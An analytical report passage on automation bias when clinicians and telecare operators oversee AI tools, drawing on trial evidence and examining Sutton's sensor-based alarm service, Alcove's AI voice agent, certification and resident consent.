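Showing dispatchers the alert made little difference. Among the flagged calls that were cardiac arrests, they recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the software had typically flagged the call about 20 seconds earlier.

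Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers apparently did not comply with the alerts, which is a strong conclusion to draw from these numbers. Dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the software had flagged, so full compliance could have added only 9.5 percentage points, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the alert may have had no effect or may have prevented most of the misses it could have.

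In 22 arrests, the dispatcher had a correct alert on the screen but did not recognise the arrest. One likely reason is that the group that saw the alerts received 2,122 false ones, nearly seven for every arrest in the analysis. The software also gave no explanation of its predictions, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* If dispatchers in both groups had seen and obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full cardiac arrest response, or 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Many services would accept that because a few minutes' delay can affect whether a patient in cardiac arrest survives.

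The trial can't show whether the software caused errors of omission, because it randomised only flagged calls and the software missed about 165 arrests. Dispatchers in both groups knew the software might be listening, and the absence of an alert may have reassured them during some of those calls. The main comparison also excluded false alerts, so the trial doesn't show how often a visible false alert led to an unnecessary response.

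### Nurses and doctors who received wrong advice

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the experiment closest to remote monitoring. In a simulated remote-monitoring task, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients and rated their concern about each one from 0 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of emergency risk, with AI notes highlighting the relevant data, or with both. The American Nurses Foundation funded the study.

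*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The researchers measured how well participants' concern separated emergencies from other patients. A 100% drop means that participants no longer told the two groups apart, and a larger drop means that they worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies. Some of the misleading predictions concerned patients whom nurses without AI had judged easily.

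These figures describe the extremes, and an average day would be less extreme. Nearly all the participants were students, and the cases were historical intensive care patients, not people at home. But like the participants, a remote-monitoring nurse reads vital signs and a risk percentage on a screen.

A newer study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), also recruited mostly nurses. Its participants came from a paid online panel, and 59 reported being registered nurses and nine reported being physicians. Each judged 21 fictional cases, 11 of them with a deliberately wrong AI recommendation. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%). They rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%), a figure that includes some unanswered cases.

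Participants also trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. A service that surveys its nurses on how much they trust the software therefore learns little about whether they will overrule it. The 50% may overstate automation bias, because no one judged the cases without AI and some participants may have reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own.

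A randomised trial in Pakistan avoids this problem by comparing good and bad advice. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how 44 physicians diagnosed six fictional cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the group with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

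Consulting the AI was optional, but about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They had 75 minutes for the six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, so lack of time can hardly explain the result.

### When the AI withholds its answer

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, come closer to testing what happens when an AI stays silent. They gave 259 American clinicians the records of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, COPD or a combination. The clinicians chose treatments, including intravenous diuretics for heart failure. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the AI withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred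 to the clinician.

On the affected decisions, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions. Withholding the predictions restored some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left significantly more conditions untreated than they had without any AI, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

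Every clinician in the study did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, which no real system can do. Still, the result is worrying for home monitoring. If clinicians undertreat when software openly gives no answer, they may well do less for a patient when software has apparently checked her data and found no problem.

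Evidence from breast imaging also hints that reviewers may defer to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which incorrect prompts from computer-aided detection software led readers to miss cancers they had recognised without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes people in aviation and other monitoring tasks similarly overlooking problems that older automated systems had failed to flag.

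### How far these results apply to home monitoring

Almost all of these experiments used invented or historical cases in a single session, so participants could not phone the patient and their mistakes could not harm anyone. Researchers also plant far more AI errors than a usable product makes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial, run by the AI's own developers, in which the displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. A wrong prediction led the pathologist to make an error in 12 readings, or 0.2%.

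People may also check more carefully when the work is in their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four studies without it, experts did tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it.

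Other differences could make the problem worse in home care than in the laboratory. Participants become suspicious after seeing several absurd recommendations in a row, but a nurse whose software has been right all month has little reason to check it today. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Home-Care and Community Nursing*, a scoping review, describes research in the field as mostly development, validation and early implementation. A service can reasonably expect the experimental results to apply to its nurses in direction, but it should not use the percentages in its own risk calculations.

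### Skill after months of routine use

A nurse can overrule the AI only if she can still judge a patient without it. Colonoscopy provides some evidence that this ability can weaken. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, cites a study of 19 endoscopists who had begun to use AI routinely to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies they performed without the AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

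The study compared two periods without a control group, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. Spotting a growth on a moving image also differs from reading a week of weights and pulse rates. But home monitoring could make the loss of skill worse if the software shows nurses only flagged patients. They would then stop seeing what ordinary variation looks like, and a new nurse may never learn it. If a relative phones to say that something is wrong with an unflagged patient, she has nothing to compare that patient with.

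### Which countermeasures have evidence

Researchers have tested some of the usual countermeasures in experiments with clinicians, but others are only recommendations. The table's right-hand column gives examples of how a service could apply them.

| Countermeasure | Evidence | In a monitoring service |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Tested, but without an untrained comparison group | Teach which inputs this product ignores |
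| Showing uncertainty | Randomised trial with physicians | Mark ratings based on missing or conflicting data |
| Explanations | Tested; little protection against wrong output | List the inputs behind each rating |
| Own judgement first | Indirect evidence from pathology and imaging | Reveal the rating after the nurse has chosen hers |
| Planted test cases | Recommended for training | Add invented patients with wrong ratings |
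| Rotation | A proposal that none of these trials tested | Schedule regular sessions without AI ratings |
| Caseload limits | Indirect evidence on time pressure | Cap patients per hour using measured checking times |

Training alone doesn't stop reviewers from deferring to the AI. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped. But it suggests that being aware of automation bias, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for, is not enough.

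Showing uncertainty worked better in a later trial with a similar design. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also a preprint, reports on 72 physicians with AI training who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the AI's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light colour based on the average of three other language models' assessments. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

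The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light would also be less useful in home monitoring if all the models used readings from the same faulty scale, because they could produce the same wrong rating and turn the light green. A warning about data quality, such as "no oxygen reading for two days", may be safer because it does not depend on comparing similar models.

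Explanations have a weaker record. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that, in an earlier study led by Jabbour, systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them. In the Ohio experiment, notes on the relevant data hardly changed the effect of a wrong prediction, even when the data contradicted the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said "swept everything else away". A vendor's promise that its AI is explainable is therefore no reason to relax other safeguards.

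The case for having reviewers judge each case before seeing the AI's output rests mainly on a comparison between studies. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a suggestion, supposedly from an AI, already on display. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, experts made their own estimate before they saw the AI's, and wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%.

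*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography study in which participants also answered before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. The much smaller losses in these two studies fit the idea that people defend a judgement once they have made it. But the tasks, the readers and the share of wrong advice all differed, so answering first may explain only part of why the losses were smaller.

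Judging a reading before seeing the AI's assessment takes time, and a nurse can't do it for every reading that triggers no alarm. A service could require it for the patients most likely to deteriorate, such as those in their first two weeks after discharge, and for a random sample of the others. This also helps prevent errors of omission, because the nurse has to open charts that have no alarm.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends an independent first assessment as well. It also recommends simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice, structured checks for contradictions, and a pause to think when the AI's output conflicts with the patient's condition. The experiments above show that planting errors is feasible, but they measured how people respond to errors, not whether regular practice helps people find errors.

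Planted cases could also go on the live worklist, so that reviewers see wrong ratings more often. Suppose a nurse opens 60 unflagged charts a day and two in every 884 belong to deteriorating patients. She would see about one such patient a week, and one planted case a day would give her far more practice. Staff should know that the service plants cases, and the system must stop a planted case before anyone sends a real ambulance.

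Rotation could mean that each nurse regularly works a session without AI ratings so that she keeps using her own judgement. The colonoscopy study makes it plausible that this would help. But if rotation also moves nurses between groups of patients, patients lose the nurse who knows how they normally sound on the phone, and that knowledge is among the best defences against a wrong AI rating. It would be better to alternate sessions with and without AI ratings while keeping each nurse with the same patients.

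The evidence on time pressure is mixed, although limiting caseloads seems the most obvious way to reduce deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, but it made the resulting errors larger. Choudhury and colleagues gave half their participants 45 seconds per case and the others unlimited time, and both groups accepted about half the wrong recommendations. However, the two groups saw different cases, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of time. These results only partly support the FDA's view that urgency increases automation bias. A caseload limit is still necessary so that nurses have time to check the AI's recommendations, but it won't make them sceptical of those recommendations.

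### Ninety seconds with a "monitor" rating

A woman with heart failure has been home for two weeks. She has gained 1.6 kg in five days, her pulse has risen, and her daily steps have halved. The software rates her "monitor", which on the Sentinel study's scale means that someone should review her within 14 days. A nurse has an hour to review 40 such patients, or 90 seconds for each.

A poorly designed screen shows a green "monitor" label above the patient's weight for today, next to an "accept" button. To change the rating, the nurse has to open the full record in another program, write a justification and phone the doctor. Accepting the rating takes five seconds, while changing it takes ten minutes, which is the time she would otherwise spend on six or seven other patients. She is allowed to overrule the software, but she could hardly do it more than once or twice in the hour.

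A better screen helps the nurse decide whether the rating is doubtful and leaves the full check for later. The times below are estimates, and a service should test them with its own nurses.

| Seconds | What the screen shows | What the nurse does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | Two weeks of weight, pulse and steps on one chart, with her weight when free of excess fluid and any missing days | Sees three signals change together |
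| 30–50 | Today's symptoms, the discharge date and recent medication changes | Sees that the hospital halved the diuretic |
| 50–60 | Four ratings to choose from, and "not sure" | Chooses "urgent" |
| 60–75 | The software's rating, and the inputs it did and didn't use | Sees "monitor" and "steps and medication not used" |
| 75–90 | "Keep my rating", with a short list of reasons | Confirms, which puts the patient on today's call list |

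The medication change matters most here because it gives the nurse information that the software lacked. Without it, she would have only her impression of a graph to weigh against a system that is usually right. The list of unused inputs gives her a specific reason to doubt the label, unlike a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

A reviewer doesn't have to be sure the software is wrong to call a patient. If one missed deterioration is considered as bad as 50 unnecessary calls, a 2% chance of deterioration is enough to justify a call. The screen should therefore show the question "Could this patient need a call today?" rather than "Do you agree with the AI?" If she answers "Not sure", she or a colleague should do a longer check, and the decision should never default to the software's rating.

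The rota has to include time for these longer checks. Reviewing 40 patients at 90 seconds each takes an hour, and if the nurse sends four of them for a ten-minute check, the service needs another 40 minutes of staff time. If the rota covers only the hour, she has to leave other patients unreviewed in order to disagree with the AI.

The nurse's decision also has to change what the system does. The software should hold back any automatic message telling the patient that her readings are stable, and the next morning's reading should not lower the rating again until someone has spoken to the patient. None of this helps if "monitor" cases don't appear on the nurse's list until day 14, so the service should put every recently discharged patient on the list, whatever the rating.

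The call may reveal that the patient has moved her scale onto a carpet and feels well. This doesn't make the nurse's decision a mistake. When the chance of deterioration is just above 2%, about 49 of every 50 calls will find nothing wrong. A manager who asks the nurse to justify each of them will teach her to press "accept" instead.

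## Overseeing AI in telecare alarm centres

A nurse who doubts a "monitor" rating can look at the patient's weight chart and medication list before she phones. An operator in a telecare alarm centre usually has neither of these records and no clinical training. The operator learns that somebody has pressed a pendant, or that a sensor has recorded no movement since last night, and has to talk to the resident to find out whether anything is wrong.

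Most telecare alarm calls are not emergencies. NHS England's *Technology enabled care referral guidance* reports that there are more than 200 telecare providers. The ten largest have about a million alarm connections, half the total, and handle over 93% of their alarm calls without involving the emergency services. Even so, ambulance services receive about 2,600 calls a day from telecare providers. In a North West Ambulance Service audit of 3,000 such calls, 32% led to a trip to an emergency department.

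The sensor data describe behaviour, which is harder to interpret than a vital sign. An oxygen level of 80% is an emergency in any home if the reading is real, but a kettle that nobody has switched on by 10am could mean a stroke, a lie-in or a night at a daughter's house. In *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (2025), an evaluation of services in three English councils, a relative describes her mother leaving the house one afternoon. This looked normal, but the relative knew it was highly unusual in the circumstances and called for an emergency response. She doubted any monitoring centre could know her mother as well as she did.

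Phoning the resident fills some of these gaps, but operators can misjudge the call too. TSA's *Response from The Telecare Services Association* (2025) describes a coroner's findings after the death of a careline user known only as YZ. The coroner identified missed opportunities to investigate further during the alarm call and find the right response, and warned that similar users would remain at risk unless TSA amended its guidelines. TSA, now called the TEC (technology enabled care) Services Association, is the sector's membership and advisory body. A fair test of AI in an alarm centre would therefore compare it with how operators actually perform, including the mistakes they make.

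### Sutton's service, from sensor to front door

The London Borough of Sutton has described its service in unusual detail. Sutton Council's *Access Assure, Technology Enabled Care*, a transparency record on the UK government's website since January 2025, lists the models, the test data and the people who respond. Medequip Connect runs the alarm centre and the responders under a five-year contract worth £7m, according to Computer Weekly. The Access Group supplies the software, Access Assure. The council expected the service to reach 2,000 residents. It works in six steps:

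1. The resident gets a hub and a set of sensors. Someone who has just left hospital, for example, can have a six-week package with a fall detector or alarm button, motion sensors, and smart plugs that show when an appliance is in use.
2. Fixed rules raise an alert for events such as no activity, leaving the property or not returning to a room. Statistical rules look for unusual amounts of bathroom, night-time or television activity.
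3. An anomaly detection model looks at which sensors were active in a given period and labels the whole period as normal or unusual. It combines two methods. One flags periods that are easy to separate from the rest, and the other flags periods that differ most from their closest matches in the past. A further tool indicates which sensor caused the result.
4. The alert appears on a dashboard in the alarm centre. An operator looks at the sensor activity and phones the resident. Every alert leads to a call.
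5. If the operator can't reach the resident, a responder with first aid training goes to the home within 45 minutes.
6. The operator or responder can then involve relatives, the NHS urgent community response team or an ambulance. The centre records the calls, the actions and the outcome.

Under this arrangement, the AI's alerts can do very little harm. The AI can cause an unnecessary phone call, but it can't close an alarm or treat a resident who doesn't answer as probably out. The operator never has to disagree with the software to protect someone, because the call happens anyway.

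Operators need time to make the calls, but the record doesn't show how many alarms they handle. If each of 2,000 residents set off one alert every ten days, the centre would have to make 200 calls a day, which would take nearly 17 hours at five minutes each. The record includes a 45-minute limit for responders but no deadline for the calls, only a statement that the team reviews every alert "daily".

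### What the Sutton record leaves uncertain

The anomaly model scored an auROC of 0.74, so given one unusual and one normal period, it would rank them wrongly about one time in four. The record describes this as in line with the state of the art. It doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity at the setting the service uses, so a council can't work out from it how many unusual periods the model misses or how many needless calls it causes.

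Another problem with the score is that The Access Group tested the model on sensor data from its own employees' homes. The record doesn't give their ages, but people with jobs at a software company probably move around more, and more predictably, than an 85-year-old with dementia. The test also measured whether the model agreed with labels the developers had produced by hand with statistical methods, not whether it finds falls, infections or anything else that harms residents.

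In use, each resident has a separate model that learns only from that resident's data and retrains every week. This avoids judging an 85-year-old by an employee's routine, but the model can come to treat a slow decline as normal, like the weight alarm whose baseline rises with the patient's weight. Access Assure also fits trend lines over longer periods, such as 90 days of bathroom visits, which should catch some of these changes.

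A six-week package gives the model little time to learn a person's routine. Most such platforms need up to 28 days to get a clear picture of it, according to TSA's *Proactive & Preventative Services* (2023), and Sutton's partners give 30 days for Access Assure, which leaves 12 days of the package. The model will also have learned the routine of someone recovering from a hospital stay. One of the three councils in *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* planned a similar six-week service, but hospitals sent information late and installers couldn't always fit the sensors soon enough to record a baseline. After six months the council shifted towards assessments and long-term monitoring.

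Sutton relies on its other alarms to catch events that the anomaly model misses. In the record's example, if a resident falls in the bathroom, the no-activity rule or the fall detector is likely to catch it. This is a sensible design, but the alarms don't fail independently. The model and the no-activity rule both depend on the home's sensors and on the hub, so a dead battery or an unplugged hub can disable both. The fall detector helps only if the resident is wearing it. Neither the fall detector nor the no-activity rule is much use for a slow problem such as a urinary infection.

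The backup can also be slow. Suppose an 84-year-old man falls in his bathroom at 6am and has left his pendant by the bed. In the record's example, an alert appears when a resident has not left the bathroom for over an hour. If the alert appears at 7.05, the operator phones at 7.10 and the responder takes the full 45 minutes, help arrives at 7.55, nearly two hours after the fall. With a shorter limit, help would reach him sooner, but operators would also call residents who were only taking a long bath.

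Access Assure also uses a large language model, GPT-4o, to turn each resident's figures into a 120-word summary every week. The Access Group checked about 100 of these summaries for invented or inaccurate content. Even if all 100 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit), which would mean 60 faulty summaries a week for 2,000 residents. Gross inventions are less likely because the software calculates the figures first. But a summary can still mislead when every number is accurate, for instance by describing fewer trips to the kitchen as a settled routine when the resident has stopped eating.

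An error in a summary may matter more than a needless alert because it can affect someone's care for months. At the end of the six weeks, the tool's summary of the resident's independence serves as evidence of the care they still need. Nobody phones the resident to check each sentence, so the social worker who reads the summary should be able to see the figures it is based on.

### Later evidence from Sutton and elsewhere

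Sutton's partners have since reported that 45.8% of the people the service supports have lived at home longer than they otherwise could have, that 50.4% avoided a move into residential care, and that the service avoided 660 ambulance call-outs in 2024. These figures appear in TSA's *From door knocks to digital* (2026), which announces an award for the service.

The announcement doesn't explain how these figures were calculated. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how long residents would have stayed at home without sensors. The 660 avoided call-outs are also credited to the 45-minute responders, who could have avoided many of them with ordinary pendants and no AI. The Care Quality Commission praised the council's use of technology when it rated the council "Good" in November 2025, but it did not test the software. *London Borough of Sutton*, a case study by the supplier, The Access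 Group, reports that families have peace of mind. No independent evaluation of the service appears to exist, and none of these sources reports how many emergencies the sensors missed.

The service has meanwhile taken on a bigger role. At 22 independent living sites with more than 500 residents, sensors and phone calls have replaced housing officers' weekly visits. Sensors can reveal within hours that a resident hasn't made her usual tea, but those described in the record wouldn't detect a bruise, an empty fridge or a smell of gas, which a visiting officer might notice.

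Evidence from other councils is also thin. *Adoption and spread of home sensors for technology-enabled remote monitoring* (Potter, Stockwell and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the English literature up to July 2024 for a research centre run by the University of Oxford and RAND Europe, with public funding. It found 21 usable sources, only five of them academic. Most of the case studies had 30 users or fewer, and suppliers had co-written many of the reports that described benefits. The review found no quantitative data on long-term outcomes and no council that had made such monitoring a standard service.

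One review describes a case in which sensors detected a change in a person's behaviour, nobody acted on it, and the person died. Other sources were unclear about who should respond to an alert and how quickly. In a separate evaluation, three organisations tried the same AI sensor product and all three abandoned it. Staff had worried that they would have to respond to everything on the dashboard, and managers and front-line workers never agreed on what the product was for.

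The same research centre then studied three councils, identified only by pseudonyms, between August 2024 and April 2025. For *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, researchers interviewed 51 staff and other professionals, 16 family carers and three service users. Many interviewees believed that the sensors shortened the time people spent on the floor after a fall and let them live more independently. The researchers had also planned an economic analysis but couldn't get the data. None of the councils routinely recorded quality of life, and a survey in one of them had at most 12 usable respondents.

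The three councils divided the oversight differently:

- In "Riverbourne", a separate team in the alarm centre reviewed activity data and contacted families.
- In "Eastvale", the supplier handled urgent alerts such as falls, but relatives had to watch for gradual changes. Staff feared that a family might take this on and be unable to keep it up.
- In "Steelgate", the sensors sent no urgent alerts at all because they didn't work with the council's existing emergency service.

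Residents with the same sensors could therefore have a professional watching the data, a family member watching it, or nobody watching at night. Maintenance varied too. Riverbourne couldn't check battery levels remotely and sent someone to each home every six months. The record for Sutton mentions a "digital heartbeat" from the devices but not who acts when it stops.

Staff also used the data to settle disagreements. In Riverbourne, a paid carer wanted more hours, saying a client stayed up until 2am, but the sensors showed the client in bed from 11pm. A family there felt the data had led social workers to underestimate the danger of their grandmother's wandering. A social worker in Sutton, by contrast, said sensor data had saved a resident from an unnecessarily restrictive care package. Sensor data can correct a person's account, but it can also make an incomplete account seem more reliable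 than it is. To tell the difference, an operator or social worker needs to know what the sensors don't measure.

### Alcove's agent, which answers the alarm itself

Alcove, a British telecare company, gives AI a more powerful role. When someone presses a pendant or sets off a fall detector, a voice agent called Amy answers and asks whether they need help. If the caller confirms twice that they are safe, the agent ends the call and logs it. If the caller is silent, sounds distressed or gives an unclear answer, it passes the call to an operator.

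| | Sutton | Alcove |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI | Raises extra alerts from sensor data | Answers alarm calls and closes some of them |
| Who first speaks to the resident | An operator | The AI agent |
| If the resident doesn't respond | A responder visits within 45 minutes | An operator takes over the call |
| Most dangerous error | No alert, so nobody phones | A mistaken "all is well", so the call ends |
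| Published evidence on missed emergencies | None | "Zero missed", without the number of emergencies |

In the presentation *AI ARC of the Future* (Aldridge and Cash, March 2026), Alcove reported 300 pilot users and said an AI agent had resolved 71% of false alarms without an operator. The pilot excluded people with epilepsy, safeguarding concerns or other high risks, and smoke and fire alarms always went straight to staff. Alcove tested the agent on structured scenarios and required 100% accuracy before using it with residents. Staff monitored the calls in real time throughout the pilot.

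The 71% refers only to false alarms. TSA's *Award-winning AI triage pilot resolves over half of alarm calls* (2026), an announcement by Alcove and its technology partners, Yokeru and Enovation, reports that the agent had answered 446 calls in total by 13 March 2026, closing 245 (54.9%) and passing on 201. The companies state that it handled every call correctly and missed no emergencies.

The announcement does not give the number of genuine emergencies among the 446 calls, and without it "zero missed" means little. If there were 31 (7% of the calls, about the highest share expected from the NHS England figures), the true miss rate could still be as high as 9% even with none missed. If there were only ten, because low-risk users were chosen for the pilot, it could be as high as 26%.

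The announcement also doesn't explain how anyone would have discovered a miss. Alcove's staff reviewed the outcomes, but while a reviewer listening to a recording can notice that the agent misheard a caller, they can't tell that a woman who calmly said she was fine had a broken hip. To find that out, someone would have to phone or visit her later, or compare the closed calls with ambulance and hospital records.

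Even if none of the 245 closed calls was an emergency, the true rate of emergencies among such calls could be as high as 1.2%. The companies expect to save more than 17,000 operator hours a year across Alcove's customers, which is about 200,000 closed calls if each call takes five minutes. If one in every 1,000 of those calls were wrongly closed, 200 people a year would be left without help, and a pilot of this size can't detect an error rate that low.

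The reported time saving is also hard to reconcile with the number of calls. Aldridge and Cash report a saving of 30 minutes per pilot user per month, which is 150 hours a month for 300 users. Even if all 245 closed calls came in a single month, that would be 37 minutes per call. The calculation may use a smaller group of early users, since Alcove was doubling the number of participants every week, but neither document explains it.

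According to the companies, TEC Quality provided independent oversight of the pilot. TEC Quality runs the sector's certification scheme. TSA, which says it works through TEC Quality to raise standards, gave the pilot an award and posted the announcement. This connection doesn't make the review wrong, but a commissioner should ask to see TEC Quality's findings and the full evaluation report. An evaluation by someone outside the sector, with access to ambulance data, would be more convincing.

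Alcove now plans to make the agent the default for all eligible alarms. This would change the oversight as well as the scale. The pilot tested the agent with staff listening in, but the company can hardly listen to every call if it also wants to save operators' time.

### How a spoken check can go wrong

Silence is the easiest problem to design for, and both services respond to it by sending for a person. A reassuring but wrong answer is more dangerous, because it may lead either an operator or an AI agent to end the call.

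The Scottish Ambulance Service's *Emergency Call Artificial Intelligence Pilot Trial* notes that patients' words occasionally don't match how ill they are, which makes assessment difficult even for trained call handlers. Such a mismatch is likely for many telecare users. Among people with home sensors, 36% in Eastvale had dementia, and 47% in Riverbourne had dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Someone who has forgotten a fall may answer that nothing has happened.

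Asking twice adds little protection here, because the second answer has the same cause as the first. An open question such as "Where are you now, and what were you doing?" gives a confused caller more chance to reveal a problem. Alcove excludes high-risk users, which should keep some of these people away from the agent, although its published list doesn't name dementia. The companies say they keep reviewing eligibility, which is important because dementia can develop gradually after a resident has joined.

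Hearing loss can have a similar effect. The telecare loudspeaker may be in the hall while the resident is on the bathroom floor, and a resident who hears only the tone of a question may politely say yes. An operator who knows that the resident is deaf can speak up, repeat the question or send someone anyway. An AI agent can do this only if it has that information and instructions to use it. The published results from Alcove do not separate callers by hearing, age or accent.

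Accents are a known worry with voice AI, but there is little evidence from telecare. Silicon UK's *Police Concerned Whether AI System Could Understand ‘Brummie’ Accent* describes a trial in which West Midlands Police feared that a voice assistant for non-emergency calls might not understand local speech, although this was not a measured failure. In an alarm call, a single misheard syllable can reverse the meaning, as when "I can't get up" is heard as "I can get up". *Evaluating a Multi-Agent Voice-Enabled Smart Speaker for Care Homes* (Dehghani, Kureshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safety-focused way of evaluating voice technology in care homes. An agent for people who live alone needs testing at least as strict, because no staff are nearby.

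*AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*, a UK government announcement, describes a useful safeguard that the police have adopted. The software tells callers how it has understood their reason for calling, and they must accept or reject it. They can also always ask for a person. An alarm agent could say "I understood that you are on the floor" before it does anything else, and pass the call on if the resident objects or doesn't reply. This would help catch the software's mishearing, but not a resident's confusion.

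### Certification, fire safety and the promised standards

British alarm centres can open without certification. The main scheme, TEC Quality's Quality Standards Framework, is voluntary, and fewer than two-thirds of alarm centres hold its certificate, according to the National Fire Chiefs Council's *Technology Enabled Care Policy Position Statement* (August 2026). The council adds that certification costs money and that many providers operate without any oversight.

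Their concern comes from deaths in house fires over the past twenty years. Coroners found that providers had failed to install linked smoke alarms, had not connected existing ones to the monitoring centre, or had not replaced a broken pendant. Some operators also closed the call while a fire was still burning, failed to give firefighters the building's access code, or didn't tell the ambulance service about a resident's medical condition.

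An AI agent could in principle read out the access code every time, but it could also repeat the most dangerous of these errors by closing a call too soon. Alcove's decision to send all smoke alarms to staff is therefore well founded, although it means staff must also handle false alarms. Alarm centres passed on 39,719 false fire alarms from homes in the year to March 2025, 45% more than five years earlier. NFCC blames many of these on poor call handling and filtering. It also points out that a centre can't speak to the resident while it deals with a false signal, so it could miss a real emergency.

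The fire chiefs want every provider to hold certification from an accredited body and every operator to complete accredited training. They also call on the UK and devolved governments to review regulation and fund independent research. Their recommendations don't mention AI. Fire Safety Matters' *Growing reliance on telecare* (2026) reports that TSA's chief executive, Alyson Scurfield, welcomed the statement. However, TSA would gain from wider use of its framework.

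A certificate is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't show that a centre's AI is accurate. Alcove's centre is certified, and the company plans to contribute lessons from its pilot to future versions of the framework, which suggests that the standards for AI are still being developed. Sutton also names external auditing as a safeguard against mishandled alerts, but doesn't say whether the auditors examine the anomaly model.

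The government's *Telecare National Action Plan* (January 2025), from the Department of Health and Social Care and the technology department, announced new national standards and guidance for technology in social care, including telecare. In August 2026 the fire chiefs still welcomed this as a commitment to develop standards, so commissioners signing a contract now should not expect the standards to settle its terms. By contrast, an alarm centre in the EU whose AI ranks emergency calls will probably have to comply with the high-risk rules from December 2027.

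### Consent, refusal and residents who lack capacity

Agreeing to a pendant, which sends a signal only when someone presses it, doesn't imply agreeing to motion sensors, which record when a person sleeps, eats and goes to the toilet every day. In Sutton, health and social care staff discuss the service with the resident before referring them, and the resident may refuse it. According to Sutton Council (2025), professionals and carers can see the sensor data with the individual's consent.

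Some people refuse home sensors. In *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, an installer describes residents who mistook the sensors for cameras, and some who wanted them removed. Practitioners reported that sensors could increase anxiety and paranoia in some users of mental health services. Services withdrew the equipment from people who found it too intrusive.

Residents have a real choice to refuse only if they keep some other form of protection. The accounts from Sutton's independent living sites don't state whether someone who declines the sensors still gets a weekly visit. Alcove's presentation and announcement describe how staff select people for the AI agent, but not whether a resident can ask for a human operator every time. A general agreement to have a pendant is unlikely to count as the explicit consent that UK data protection law may require before an agent closes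 calls by itself.

If a resident in Sutton can't make an informed decision, the council supports a decision in the person's best interests under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 and the Care Act 2014. The Mental Capacity Act requires staff to assume that an adult has capacity unless they establish otherwise, and to assess capacity separately for each decision. A woman who can't manage her money may still be able to decide against a sensor in her bathroom. If she can't, those who decide for her must consider her wishes and whether a less restrictive option would do, such as sensors only in the hall and kitchen.

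The transparency record is inconsistent about consent. It describes service users who have "themselves explicitly consented" to the processing of their data, but it also provides for people who lack the capacity to decide. These people can't have given that consent, so the council needs to document another legal basis for them, possibly the public task mentioned elsewhere in the record.

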